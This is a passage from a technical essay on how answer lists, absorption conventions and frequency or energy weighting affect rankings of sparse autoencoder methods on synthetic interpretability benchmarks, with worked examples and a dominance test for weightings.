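Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on data built to suit it has little hope on a language model. This is a reasonable defence of such benchmarks, but it covers only failures on data that meets a method's assumptions. TopK assumes that clusters have equal numbers of dimensions, so the argument doesn't apply to its failure on clusters with unequal numbers.

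It also can't rank two methods that each succeed under their own assumptions. In the scaling experiment, both choices of coordinates score 0.836 when they match the generator. Suppose p is the probability that a real model's features resemble those planted before scaling, and the alternative is that they resemble those planted after it. The expected scores are then

unscaled training: 0.482 + 0.354p

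scaled training: 0.836 − 0.333p

Unscaled training is the better choice only if p is above about 52%. Someone with no idea where the features belong would therefore have almost no reason to prefer either method, even though each wins by more than 0.33 on its own generator.

Even when a benchmark matches a method's assumptions, the method may fail because of how it was trained or scored. The L1 SAE did barely better than chance on the Linear Representation Bench, yet it recovered the directions well in one of Choi and colleagues' settings, which had six times as many features in the same 768 dimensions. Both generators add up sparse directions, so the failure on the easier benchmark probably reflects tuning, training or the decision to score encoder weights. The lower-bound argument needs some assurance that the method had a fair chance to succeed.

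Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in SAE architectures and training, not in the hypothesis that features are directions. Their results show that architectures and training are a bottleneck, since no SAE recovers the features perfectly even when the hypothesis holds. But the results can't rule out that the hypothesis is also a bottleneck, because every feature in SynthSAEBench is a direction. The paper lists concepts that aren't linear directions among its limitations.

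A ranking is more convincing when the methods share assumptions, or when one method wins on a generator designed for another. Matching Pursuit's win over Matryoshka on the tree is close to the second case. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Costa and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps, while Bussmann and colleagues had used 40,000. Matryoshka's failed runs may have needed more training, and repeating them for 40,000 steps would test this with little compute.

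## Which planted features are on the answer list

A recovery score is a fraction, so the designer has to choose a denominator. If the benchmark scores all methods against the same list, removing features that no method finds raises every score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when methods find different features, or when each method has its own denominator, such as its number of latents.

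### Partial dictionaries

SynthSAEBench calculates matched cosine by dividing by the number of latents or the number of planted features, whichever is smaller. Chanin's oracle, which copies the 4,096 most frequent features, therefore scores 1.0 while covering only 25% of the 16,384 planted features. A copy of the rarest 4,096 would also score 1.0, although the 4,096 most frequent account for about 25 of the 34 features active in an average sample.

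Taking the smaller number also changes what the score measures as an SAE grows. With fewer than 16,384 latents, the score is an average over latents and ignores features without a matching latent. With more than 16,384, it is an average over features and ignores surplus latents. Suppose one SAE has 4,096 perfect latents, and another has 8,192, of which 6,000 are perfect and the rest reach a cosine of 0.15. The second SAE recovers 46% more features, but its matched cosine is 0.77, compared with 1.0 for the first. SynthSAEBench avoids this reversal by prescribing 4,096 latents for every SAE.

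Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that reconstruction training encourages such a narrow SAE to mix features, but they count this as a failure because they want architectures that learn clean features even when there are fewer latents than features. The feature trees in their generator show how large this conflict can be. The 4,096 most frequent features include 2,048 that sit one level above the bottom of a tree. Of these, 352 have all four children on the list and 1,696 have none.

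Suppose an SAE gives one of those 1,696 parents a latent and its four children none. On most of the parent's firings, one of the children also fires, at about the same strength. If one always did, and the children were equally common, the direction with the smallest squared error would be the parent plus a quarter of each child, which has a cosine of 0.89 with the parent. An SAE that reconstructed as well as its size allowed would then fall below a 0.9 cosine threshold on a feature that the oracle gets exactly right.

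### Features that the network never stored

The answer list can also depend on a trained network. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions, with each feature 10% less important than the one before. The network stored 22 features well and shrank the directions of the other ten almost to zero. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the feature's direction.

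Bal's list includes only the 22 stored features of the original 32. A TopK SAE with four active latents recovered all 22, so it scores 100% on that list. Two of the ten dropped features also passed the threshold, so the SAE scores 75% on the original 32.

| | Recovered of the 22 | Recovered of all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active latents | 22 (100%) | 24 (75%) |
| TopK, 13 active latents | 18 (82%) | 21 (66%) |

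Using the longer list leaves the ranking unchanged but halves the lead, from 18 percentage points to 9. Luck may explain most of the extra matches. Cosine similarity ignores length, so even a direction that has shrunk almost to zero can match a latent. With 128 random latents in eight dimensions, a random direction has about an 11% chance of exceeding 0.9 similarity with at least one of them, so about one in ten dropped features should match by luck.

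Bal's shorter list is the fairer test of the SAE, because an SAE can't recover features that the activations no longer contain. The full list is better for testing whether a researcher could use the SAE to discover everything that varied in the original data. The counts vary widely between runs. In Bal's earlier runs, SAEs with 13 active latents recovered an average of only 11% of the 22 features, compared with 82% here. Passing the threshold also doesn't guarantee a working latent, since two of the 22 features that the better SAE recovered have latents that never fire for them.

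### Averaging over latents or over features

Bal calls the share of listed features recovered "precision", but it is closer to recall, because it says nothing about latents that match no feature. Averages over latents have the opposite gap. Suppose the answer list is dog, cat, snow and car, and two SAEs have four latents each:

| | Latents and their firing F1 | Mean over latents | Mean over features |
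|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE | dog 0.9, dog 0.9, dog 0.9, cat 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Second SAE | dog 0.7, cat 0.7, snow 0.7, car 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first SAE wins if the designer averages over latents, although it misses half of the list.

On SynthSAEBench, the best SAE has a firing F1 of about 0.88, averaged over its latents, with each latent scored against its best match among all 16,384 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report 0.974 for supervised classifiers (probes), averaged over the 4,096 most frequent features, with one probe per feature.

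The probes' score shows that a linear readout of the activations can detect those features, so the SAEs' errors can't all come from superposition noise that hides them. But the gap of about 0.09 does not measure how much worse the SAE detects the same features. If its latents matched 3,500 of the 4,096 features with an F1 of 0.88 each, and the rest had no latent, its mean over features would be only 0.75. A bad duplicate of a good latent also lowers the mean over latents without making any feature harder to detect.

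A like-for-like comparison would take each of the 4,096 features, choose its best latent and threshold on one set of samples, and measure F1 on another. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg, uses this procedure for labelled categories in real embedding models. The probes would still have the advantage of training on labels, so they are better understood as an upper bound than as a competing method.

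### When a child never fires without its parent

In the first section's example of "dog" and "golden retriever", one latent for the sum of parent and child replaced two active units. Its cosine with each was 0.71, which passes a threshold of 0.7 but not 0.8. If the child were 1.5 times as strong as the parent, the latent's cosine with the child would be 0.83, which passes both thresholds. SynthSAEBench's trees have four levels, and a latent that merged a whole branch from root to tip would have a cosine of 0.5 with each of its four features.

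Peng and colleagues use a family of three features (pet, cat and dog) to show how the best description changes with the number of latents. Suppose every pet is either a cat or a dog, both are equally common, and all strengths are 1. The last column of the table gives the firing F1 of the best latent for each feature, averaged over the three features.

| Latents | Learned directions | Active per pet sample | Squared error | Cosine above 0.8 | Mean F1 |
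|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | twice pet, plus cat and dog | 1 | 25% | 1 of 3 | 0.78 |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | 1 | 0% | 0 of 3 | 0.89 |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | 2 | 0% | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |

Going from one latent to two removes the reconstruction error and improves firing F1, but the number of features recovered at 0.8 drops from one to zero.

Now suppose some pets are neither cats nor dogs. Pet fires on 10% of samples: 4% with cat, 4% with dog and 2% alone. Three latents for pet, pet + cat and pet + dog describe each pet sample exactly with one active latent. This dictionary is as large as the planted one and has an L0 of 0.10 instead of 0.18. But its pet latent fires on only a fifth of the samples that contain a pet. Researchers call this absorption because the more specific latents fire in place of the general one.

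*Tree SAE* (2026) treats absorption as a defect that leaves the general latent with blind spots. It also criticises composite latents, such as one for "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle", because they prevent the SAE from learning an atomic and unique set of features. It concedes that a composite can reconstruct the data equally well at a lower L0. Unlike absorption, however, composites require extra latents. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents but 100 composite ones.

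Some evidence from real models also suggests that absorption results from tight limits on the SAE. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of different sizes on text embeddings and looked for a latent that fires on words beginning with "a". The best such latent fired on 96% of test words beginning with "ab" in the SAE with 512 latents, 24% in the one with 2,048 and 95% in the one with 131,072. In the 2,048-latent SAE, a latent that mixed "a" with "ab" fired on most of those words instead. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest one.

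The opposing view is that the merged description is as good as the planted one, or better. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use a generator that shows how much depends on the designer's definition of a child. Each of their child directions is the parent direction v plus a part of its own, αr, where α sets the size of that part. A sample is the sum of k active children. Giving each child its own latent costs λ per active latent, or λk, and leaves no error. Using one latent for v costs λ but loses the children's own parts, which adds a squared error of α²k. The single latent is therefore the cheaper choice when

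λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.33 for four. With one active child, the single latent never wins because it doesn't reduce the number of active latents. TopK SAEs trained on this data switched within one active latent of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

Zhang and colleagues define absorption as one parent latent replacing the children, and they count v + αr as the correct latent for a child. At α = 1, that latent is the sum of two equally strong directions at right angles, which SynthSAEBench would treat as a merger and give a cosine of 0.71. The description favored by SynthSAEBench's scoring has separate latents for v and each r, so it needs k + 1 active latents instead of k. Under the penalty used in *HiPACE*, this description always scores worse than one with latents for v + αr.

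In a language model, the parent is usually a label that a researcher chose, such as "begins with s". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) argues that the absorption rate depends on that label. In one SAE, the latent that best fitted "begins with s" had a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.76, and a latent for "st" fired on some of the words it missed. Across 31 SAEs, the paper found 7,067 latents that stood in for a parent latent in this way, and none was a narrower version of the parent latent. This result is partly guaranteed, because a narrower version would fire only where the parent latent does, and these latents fire where it is silent. But it fits the view that absorption is an overlap between two of the model's own concepts, neither of which has to match the label.

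### When the planted dictionary is the only answer

A theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gives conditions under which the planted dictionary has no serious competitor. Suppose M planted directions describe every sample exactly, with at most K active at once. Any small group of directions must be safely far from linear dependence, and the same must hold for any competing dictionary. The features must also be rich, which means roughly that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths that vary freely. Formally, the coefficients seen for each set must not fit inside finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. Under these conditions:

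- No exact dictionary can limit itself to fewer than K active latents, however many latents it has.
- An exact dictionary with M latents and a limit of K must be the planted one, apart from the order of its latents.
- An exact dictionary with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K active ones on some sample.

The condition on linear dependence deals with a familiar ambiguity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that when directions overlap heavily, different sparse sums from one dictionary can produce the same activation. The first section's example of three directions in a plane had this problem. Hierarchy causes a different ambiguity, which remains even if all the directions are at right angles.

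Strict hierarchy violates richness because some sets of features never appear by themselves. For example, cat and dog never occur without pet. The theorem's conclusion also fails, since the absorbed dictionary for pets has three latents, like the planted one, but needs at most one active at a time, while the planted one needs two. Of the 4,096 most frequent features in SynthSAEBench, 3,968 are children, so the theorem can't justify that part of the answer list. The theorem gives more support to the benchmark of Korznikov and colleagues, where features fire independently and vary in strength, although independent firing sets no firm upper limit K.

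The absorbed dictionary for pets is exact only because the strengths are locked together. If pet and cat vary separately, a sample generally needs two active latents under either description, but the directions are still not unique. For a parent direction a with coefficient p, and a child direction b with coefficient c, Peng and colleagues use the identity

p·a + c·b = (p + λc)·a + c·(b − λa)

where λ is now a free number and not a penalty. The identity holds for every λ, but an ordinary SAE can use only values that keep the parent latent's activation from going negative. With p = c = 1 and the two directions at right angles:

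| λ | Learned child direction | Cosine with the planted child | Parent latent's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | child + parent | 0.71 | 0 |
| −0.5 | child + half of parent | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 0 | child | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | child − parent | 0.71 | 2 |

All four rows reconstruct the sample exactly. The first row shows absorption, where the parent latent does not fire. In the last row, both latents fire on the right samples, so firing F1 is perfect, but the child would fail a cosine threshold of 0.8. In the paper's simulations with hierarchical features, directions were less stable than firing patterns. In SAEs with 128 latents, at least 92% of latents had a counterpart with similar activations in every larger SAE, but only 61.5% had one with a similar direction.

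Before comparing a learned child direction with the planted one, the paper's scoring rule removes the part of each that lies along the parent, so all four rows would score 1 for the child. That includes the absorbed latent, so a separate test has to check whether the parent fires when it should. SynthSAEBench's matched cosine doesn't remove the parent component, and it gives the merged latent 0.71.

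SynthSAEBench's generator also lets an SAE merge a parent and child with little error, because it scales the child's strength with the parent's, keeping the two nearly proportional. If both strengths have a mean of 4.5 and a spread of 0.5, a merged latent misses only about 0.3% of the pair's squared length, compared with 0.6% if the strengths varied separately. Training on this data therefore favours merging parent and child, which then lowers the SAE's score.

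This may favour the Matryoshka SAE, whose training pushes its early latents to keep firing for general features. Rescoring the existing SAEs with each feature's ancestors projected out would show, without new training, how much of the Matryoshka SAE's lead in matched cosine depends on the convention. A designer could also change the samples to favour separate latents for parent and child more strongly, by letting parents fire alone more often and drawing each child's strength independently and with a wider spread.

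## Counting features equally or by weight

Leaving a planted feature off the answer list gives it a weight of zero in the score. A designer can also keep every feature on the list but count some more than others. Most such choices fit one formula:

weighted recovery = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here rᵢ measures how well a method found feature i, and wᵢ is that feature's weight. In the simplest case, rᵢ is 1 if some latent passes the similarity threshold and 0 otherwise, but it can also be the cosine or the firing F1 of the feature's best latent. Designers have four main options for the weights.

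- Equal weights give every feature the same say.
- Frequency weights use the firing probability pᵢ. The score is then the chance that a firing picked at random belongs to a feature the method found.
- Energy weights multiply pᵢ by the feature's mean squared coefficient when it fires, so strong features count for more.
- Importance weights are whatever values the designer assigns.

The main benchmarks for sparse autoencoders count all features equally. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark does this even though its most frequent feature fires 800 times as often as its rarest.

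### A reversal with ten features

Suppose a benchmark plants two common features that each fire on 40% of samples and eight rare ones that each fire on 1%. Method A finds only the two common features, while Method B finds one common feature and seven rare ones.

Under equal weights, A scores 2/10 and B scores 8/10. Under frequency weights, the ten features have a total weight of 2 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.01 = 0.88. A recovers features with a combined weight of 0.80, or 91% of the total, and B recovers features with a combined weight of 0.47, or 53%.

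| Weights | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20% | 80% |
| Square root of frequency | 61% | 65% |
| Frequency | 91% | 53% |
| Energy, if rare features fire three times as strongly | 53% | 68% |

The methods differ on one common feature and seven rare ones, so the winner is decided by whether the common feature outweighs the other seven combined. With frequency weights, the common feature counts for 0.40 and the seven rare ones for a total of 0.07, so A wins. With energy weights, B overtakes A once the rare features fire about 2.4 times as strongly as the common ones.

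### Squared error and energy

A designer who scores methods by reconstruction has already chosen a weighting, roughly by energy. Suppose a method reproduces the features it found exactly and contributes nothing for the others. Its error on a sample is then the sum of cᵢdᵢ over the missed features, and the mean squared length of that sum is

Σ pᵢ · E[cᵢ² when i fires] + Σ E[cᵢcⱼ] (dᵢ · dⱼ)

where the first sum runs over the missed features and the second over pairs of them. The second sum vanishes if the directions are at right angles. If they are random, its terms are positive about as often as negative and largely cancel. What remains is the total energy of the missed features. In SynthSAEBench, the most frequent feature fires on 40% of samples with a mean strength of 5, and the rarest on 0.05% with a mean strength of 4. Missing the first therefore costs about 1,250 times as much as missing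 the second.

Explained variance changes the weights a little, because an SAE's constant offset can reproduce the average contribution of a feature it missed. For a feature whose coefficient is always 1 when active, the weight drops from p to p − p². In the ten-feature example, this lowers the weight of common features from 0.40 to 0.24 but barely changes the weight of rare ones. A would still win, by 86% to 55%.

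Reconstruction no longer matches energy-weighted recovery when a method learns directions that only partly overlap with the planted ones. Some benchmarks count a latent with a cosine of 0.8 to its feature as a full recovery, but it can reproduce at most 64% of the feature's energy. They count a latent with a cosine of 0.7 as no recovery, even though it can reproduce up to 49%.

### Rescoring the log-uniform benchmark

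In Korznikov and colleagues' log-uniform setting, TopK recovered 43% of the 3,200 features and the other three SAEs recovered 7–9%. They did not publish frequency-weighted scores, but these can be estimated.

The firing probabilities run from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2, a span of 4.3 powers of ten, and the features are spread evenly along it. The most frequent share q of the features therefore covers the top 4.3q powers of ten. Adding up their probabilities gives

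share of all firings ≈ 1 − 10^(−4.3q)

If each SAE found exactly the most frequent features, the scores would be:

| | Share of features found | Estimated share of firings |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 43% | 99% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 7–9% | 50–59% |

TopK still ranks first, but its score is less than twice the others', down from about five times. Energy weights would give the same numbers, because all features in this benchmark have coefficients drawn from the same distribution.

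Assuming that each SAE found the most frequent features makes each estimate an upper limit, since no other set of the same size accounts for as many firings. This is a reasonable approximation for most of the SAEs, because almost all the features they found were among the more frequent ones. TopK would also stay first if the assumption were moderately wrong. To fall behind, it would have to lose about 40% of all firings, which would mean missing roughly the 160 most frequent features.

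Matryoshka does not fit the assumption, because it missed some of the most frequent features and found slightly more in the middle of the range. This could change its place among the three weaker methods. Suppose BatchTopK found exactly the top 7% of features, which carry 50% of the firings, and Matryoshka found 9%. Suppose also that a sixth of Matryoshka's features came from the middle of the range, where features carry almost no firings, and that it missed an equal number of the most frequent ones. Matryoshka would then lead by 9% to 7% under equal weights but trail by about 49% to 50% under frequency weights. The published ranges are too coarse to tell whether anything like this happened.

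All four SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.71, even though TopK's latents matched features with nearly all the energy and the other SAEs' latents matched features with only about half of it. The imperfect matches described above probably explain part of this. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, TopK's encoder may also often pick the wrong latents.

### When the weights cannot change the winner

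A simple test shows whether a ranking depends on the weights. Number the features from most to least frequent, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the scores of methods A and B on feature i. Let Dₖ be A's lead over the k most frequent features:

Dₖ = (a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … + (aₖ − bₖ)

If Dₖ is zero or more for every k, A scores at least as well as B under every weighting that never gives a rarer feature more weight than a more common one. If Dₖ is negative for any k, B scores better than A under at least one such weighting.

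The proof uses summation by parts. Each difference aᵢ − bᵢ equals Dᵢ − Dᵢ₋₁, with D₀ = 0. Substituting this into the weighted difference and collecting the terms gives

Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) = (w₁ − w₂)D₁ + (w₂ − w₃)D₂ + … + (wₙ₋₁ − wₙ)Dₙ₋₁ + wₙDₙ

If the weights never rise as features get rarer, every bracket on the right is zero or more, and so is wₙ. If every D is also zero or more, then so is the whole sum, and A wins or ties. Conversely, suppose A trails B on the k most frequent features for some k. If those features have a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of 0, the weights still never rise as features get rarer, but B wins.

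Features with equal frequencies should get equal weights, so the test is needed only at values of k where the frequency changes. The ten-feature example has two such values. A leads 2 to 1 on the two common features (k = 2) but trails 2 to 8 on all ten (k = 10), so neither method passes and the winner depends on the designer's weights. In the setting of Korznikov and colleagues where all features fire equally often, there is only one value to check, and TopK leads there by 99.9% to almost nothing.

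So if two methods each find exactly the most frequent features down to some cutoff, the one that finds more features wins under every weighting of this kind. The ranking can reverse only if one method misses some common features and finds rarer ones instead.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* comes close to applying this test. It split the planted features by frequency into five equal-sized groups, and its BeFOND method led the baseline SAEs in every group. BeFOND would therefore lead under any weighting that gives features in the same group equal weight, even one that favours rare features. But each group contains about 3,300 features, so BeFOND could trail on the 100 most frequent and still lead in the top group overall. A weighting concentrated on those 100 would then reverse the result.

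The test also assumes that the weights follow frequency, but energy weights may not. Oozeer and colleagues planted features in four buckets by frequency and strength, and each bucket's share of the total weight depends heavily on the weighting rule. The shares below are calculated from their stated probabilities and strengths.

| Bucket | Equal | Frequency | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and strong | 26% | 5% | 10% |
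| Frequent and strong | 23% | 45% | 87% |
| Rare and weak | 28% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Frequent and weak | 23% | 44% | 3% |

Suppose one method finds all the rare, strong features and another finds all the frequent, weak ones. With frequency weights, the second method wins 44% to 5%, but with energy weights, the first wins 10% to 3%. The test has to order the features by energy instead if it is to cover energy weights.

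### The recovery principle

If SAEs learned features strictly from most to least frequent, the choice of weights would rarely matter. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's recovery principle, a theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, gives conditions under which a dictionary too small to hold every feature must at least contain the most frequent ones.

The theorem compares each feature's firing probability with the tail mass, the summed probability of all the features that would be left over if the SAE's m latents went to the m most frequent ones:

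T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + p_M

where M is the number of planted features. The SAE must recover feature i, in both direction and firing, whenever

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

The constant C depends on how strict the definition of recovery is, but not on the number of latents or features.

A dictionary that copies the m most frequent features makes errors only on samples where some rarer feature fires, and the share of such samples is at most T(m). The lowest possible squared error is therefore at most proportional to T(m). An SAE without feature i would have error proportional to pᵢ from the samples that contain it. If pᵢ is large enough compared with T(m), that SAE could not be close to the lowest possible error.

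The hard part is ruling out that the SAE describes those samples well with an unrelated combination of latents. Peng and colleagues show that if an SAE reconstructs mixtures of a set of features well, some equally large set of its latents must span almost the same subspace as those features. Comparing sets of features that share only feature i then isolates that feature's direction. They also published computer-checked versions of their proofs.

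Like the paper's uniqueness theorem, this one needs directions that are safely far from linear dependence and strengths that vary freely. It also requires that every sample contain exactly K active features and that the SAE use at most K latents. Whenever one feature fires, every other feature must have some minimum probability of being absent. The SAE's squared error must be within a fixed factor of the lowest error possible at its size.

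Even then, the guarantee is weak. If firing probabilities fall as 1/rank^α with α above 1, the number of features it covers is proportional to m^(1 − 1/α). For α = 2, an SAE with 4,096 latents is guaranteed to contain the 64 most frequent features if C is 1, and fewer if C is larger. Quadrupling the latents only doubles that number. For α = 1.2, the same calculation gives about one feature.

The guarantee is of no use on SynthSAEBench. Features beyond the 4,096 most frequent fire about nine times in total in an average sample, which is the tail mass, while the most frequent feature has a probability of only 0.4. The benchmark's trees also break the condition that any feature can be absent when another fires. A second theorem allows for a hierarchy, but it covers only families of one parent and two children, and guarantees only that the SAE correctly identifies when those features fire.

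In the log-uniform benchmark, the SAEs have as many latents as there are features, so the tail mass and the lowest possible error are both zero. The SAEs left 29% of the variance unexplained, so they were far from the optimum that the theorem requires, and its apparent guarantee of full recovery does not apply to them.

In simulations, trained SAEs did much better than the guarantee. Peng and colleagues planted 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, with exactly eight active on each sample, and scored each SAE by the largest n for which it had found at least 90% of the n most frequent features. This score is itself a strict form of weighting. In the ten-feature example, A scores 2 and B at most 1, although B finds four times as many features. The score can also magnify small differences. An SAE that missed every eleventh of the 4,096 features would score 4,096, while one that missed every ninth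 would score 80.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size on two real text-embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (cosine of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE, and frequent features were more likely to persist. This is some indirect evidence for the recovery principle, but without planted features nobody can check whether the persistent directions are the true ones.

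### A reconstruction error that ignores frequency

Reconstruction error doesn't have to favour frequent features. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, define a version that counts every planted feature equally. They match latents to features one to one by absolute cosine. For each feature, they take only the samples where it fires and compare its true contribution, cᵢdᵢ, with the contribution of its matched latent, zⱼwⱼ:

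errorᵢ = mean of ‖cᵢdᵢ − zⱼwⱼ‖² / mean of ‖cᵢdᵢ‖²

The frequency-invariant error is the plain average of these values over all features that fire at least once.

| What the matched latent does when its feature fires | Error |
|---|---|
| Reproduces the contribution exactly | 0 |
| Has the right direction but half the strength | 0.25 |
| Stays silent | 1 |
| Has the right strength but a direction at right angles | 2 |
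| Has the right strength but the opposite direction | 4 |

If the features' errors do not interact and no latent fires at the wrong time, the ordinary squared error is, up to a constant, the average of the same per-feature values weighted by energy, so the two scores differ only in their weights. In the ten-feature example, if all strengths are equal and each missed feature's latent stays silent, the ordinary error is 9% for A and 47% for B, while the frequency-invariant error is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

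The new score excludes samples where the feature is absent. A latent that gives the right value whenever its feature fires therefore has an error of zero, even if it also fires on every other sample. Firing F1 would penalize those extra firings.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on 32 planted features in 16 dimensions, with three active in each sample, and varied the exponent that sets how unequal the feature frequencies are. They compared an ordinary SAE, TopK, two kinds of Matryoshka SAE and their own ordered SAE, which extends Matryoshka training to give each latent a definite rank. When the frequencies were nearly equal, the ordered SAE, TopK and Matryoshka all had a matched cosine of about 0.9. The ordered SAE had a higher ordinary reconstruction error than TopK and the ordinary SAE, but its matched cosine stayed competitive as the frequencies became more unequal.

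Across methods and exponents, the frequency-invariant error tracked matched cosine much better than the ordinary error did. When TopK and the ordered SAE had about the same frequency-invariant error as the ordinary SAE, they also had about the same matched cosine, even though their ordinary errors differed.

This supports the idea that ordinary error hides failures on rare features, but the scores agree partly by construction, because matched cosine also counts every feature equally and both scores match latents to features by direction. The setting is also so small, at 16 dimensions, that the best of 32 random latents would typically have a cosine of about 0.5 with a given feature. The ordered and Matryoshka SAEs also had an advantage, because their training used the planted frequency exponent, which nobody knows for a language model.

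### Arguments for each weighting

Equal weights suit a researcher who wants an inventory of what a model represents, because each feature is a separate discovery and finding a common one again adds nothing. But the weight a concept gets then depends on how finely the benchmark's designer divides it into features. Suppose a benchmark has a feature "colour" that fires on 10% of samples, and the designer replaces it with ten shades that never occur together and fire on 1% each. Colour now counts ten times as much under equal weights, but its total is unchanged under frequency or energy weights, as long as the shades fire as strongly as "colour" did.

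Equal weights can also penalise a method for missing features that are too rare to learn. The rarest features in the log-uniform setting fire about three times in a million samples, so an SAE trained on that many samples would have only about three examples of each. A designer could leave such features out or report them separately.

Frequency-weighted recovery is roughly the share of the features active on a random sample that the SAE has captured, so it describes what a user would meet in practice. Weighting by frequency also makes the answer list less important. Measured against all the planted features of SynthSAEBench, Chanin's oracle scores 25% when features count equally and about 74% when they are weighted by frequency.

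However, a feature's frequency depends on the data as much as on the model. A feature for legal language is common in contracts and rare in recipes, so the same SAE can score differently on the two. The training data also affects what an SAE learns. When Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of the same size on different text collections, pairs of SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions.

Energy weights are appropriate when the reconstruction itself will be used, for instance when researchers replace a model's activations with the SAE's output and want the model to behave as before. But a strong signal isn't necessarily useful. Oozeer and colleagues argue that features which fire often but not strongly may be especially valuable for interpretability. A benchmark designer who agreed might give the most weight to features in the middle of the frequency range. The dominance test would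 not apply, because this weighting favours some rarer features over the most common ones.

Rare features can matter most of all. A feature that fires when a model is about to deceive its user might be active on one sample in 100,000. Its frequency weight would be tiny, but a safety team might care about it more than about every feature for punctuation. One way to express this is to let vᵢ be the cost of missing one firing of feature i and set

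wᵢ = pᵢ · vᵢ

The deception feature fires 10,000 times less often than a feature that fires on one sample in ten. It deserves equal weight if each missed firing matters 10,000 times as much, which is plausible for a serious enough danger. Weighting by frequency treats every missed firing as equally important, while equal weighting treats the importance of a missed firing as exactly proportional to the feature's rarity. Neither assumption is likely to hold across a whole dictionary.

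Importance weights for synthetic features are arbitrary, because the features in a random dictionary don't mean anything. A designer who is free to choose the weights can often choose which method wins. The argument that rare features can be important therefore better supports reporting them separately than putting made-up weights into a single score.

The most useful result to publish would be the cumulative curve, which shows, for every k, how many of the k most frequent features each method found. Anyone could then use the summation formula to calculate the score for any frequency-based weighting from this curve. If two methods' curves never cross, the method with the higher curve ranks higher under every weighting that doesn't favour rare features.

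### Whether weighting alone has changed a published ranking

No published comparison on planted features shows a ranking that changes because of weighting alone. Papers usually report one set of weights, and where two scores disagree, they also differ in other ways. On SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit wins on reconstruction, which weights features by energy, and Matryoshka wins on recovery, which weights them equally. Weighting may not explain this split, because an SAE can reconstruct better by overfitting superposition noise, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe Matching Pursuit does, without finding more of the common features.

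A second test by Wang and colleagues shows a similar but smaller disagreement between scores. With 100 planted features in 80 dimensions, a Matryoshka SAE with fixed groups had a slightly higher matched cosine than the ordinary SAE (0.502 versus 0.479), but also a higher reconstruction error (0.034 versus 0.026). The ordered SAE did best on both scores, with a matched cosine of 0.814 and an error of 0.007, so the choice of score changes only which of the other two ranks second.

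The closest example to a real reversal comes from a language model, which has no planted ground truth. Wang and colleagues trained ordered and Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B and measured how well the directions agreed between training runs with different random seeds. Over the first 1,000 or so latents, agreement was higher for the ordered SAE than for a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen groups. The ranking switched somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 latents, and the Matryoshka SAE had higher agreement over the whole dictionary. On the smaller model Pythia-70M, the switch came at about 128 latents. The ordered SAE would therefore win under a score that gives enough weight to the early latents, while the Matryoshka SAE would win if all latents counted equally. This comparison is looser than the dominance test, however, because the first 1,000 latents of two different SAEs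 need not represent the same features.

Counting planted features equally rather than by weight is most likely to reverse the ranking of two methods when they treat rare features differently during training. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) changes the weights in the reconstruction loss, which on synthetic data improved the reconstruction of planted features that were not very sparse. BeFOND changes the learning speed by dividing each latent's update by roughly its expected firing frequency, and its paper proves that rare and common features then have the same local learning rate. Either change could make a method better at finding rare features but worse at finding common ones. Matryoshka shows a mild version of this trade-off in the log-uniform benchmark, and plotting the cumulative curves for the existing SAEs from that experiment could settle whether it changes the ranking.

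## Whether true attributions describe the data or the model

Benchmarks for attribution methods, which score input variables instead of learning directions, also need an answer list. An input matters under data-based truth if it is associated with the target, and under model-based truth if the model uses it. The two lists often agree, but they differ for suppressor variables, the noise-cancelling inputs mentioned in the first section.

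### An input that carries only noise

Suppose a model has to predict a signal s from two inputs:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Here d is noise unrelated to s, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. Without x₂, a model could explain only half of the target's variance. A method that credits x₂ produces a false positive under data-based truth but is correct under model-based truth, where x₂ matters as much as x₁.

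In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) took true attributions to describe the data and worked out how popular methods treat a slightly more general version of this example. Under their definition, an input can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. This determines which inputs should get no credit, but not how much the others should get.

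Three kinds of method show the disagreement.

- The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with each input. In the example it is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.
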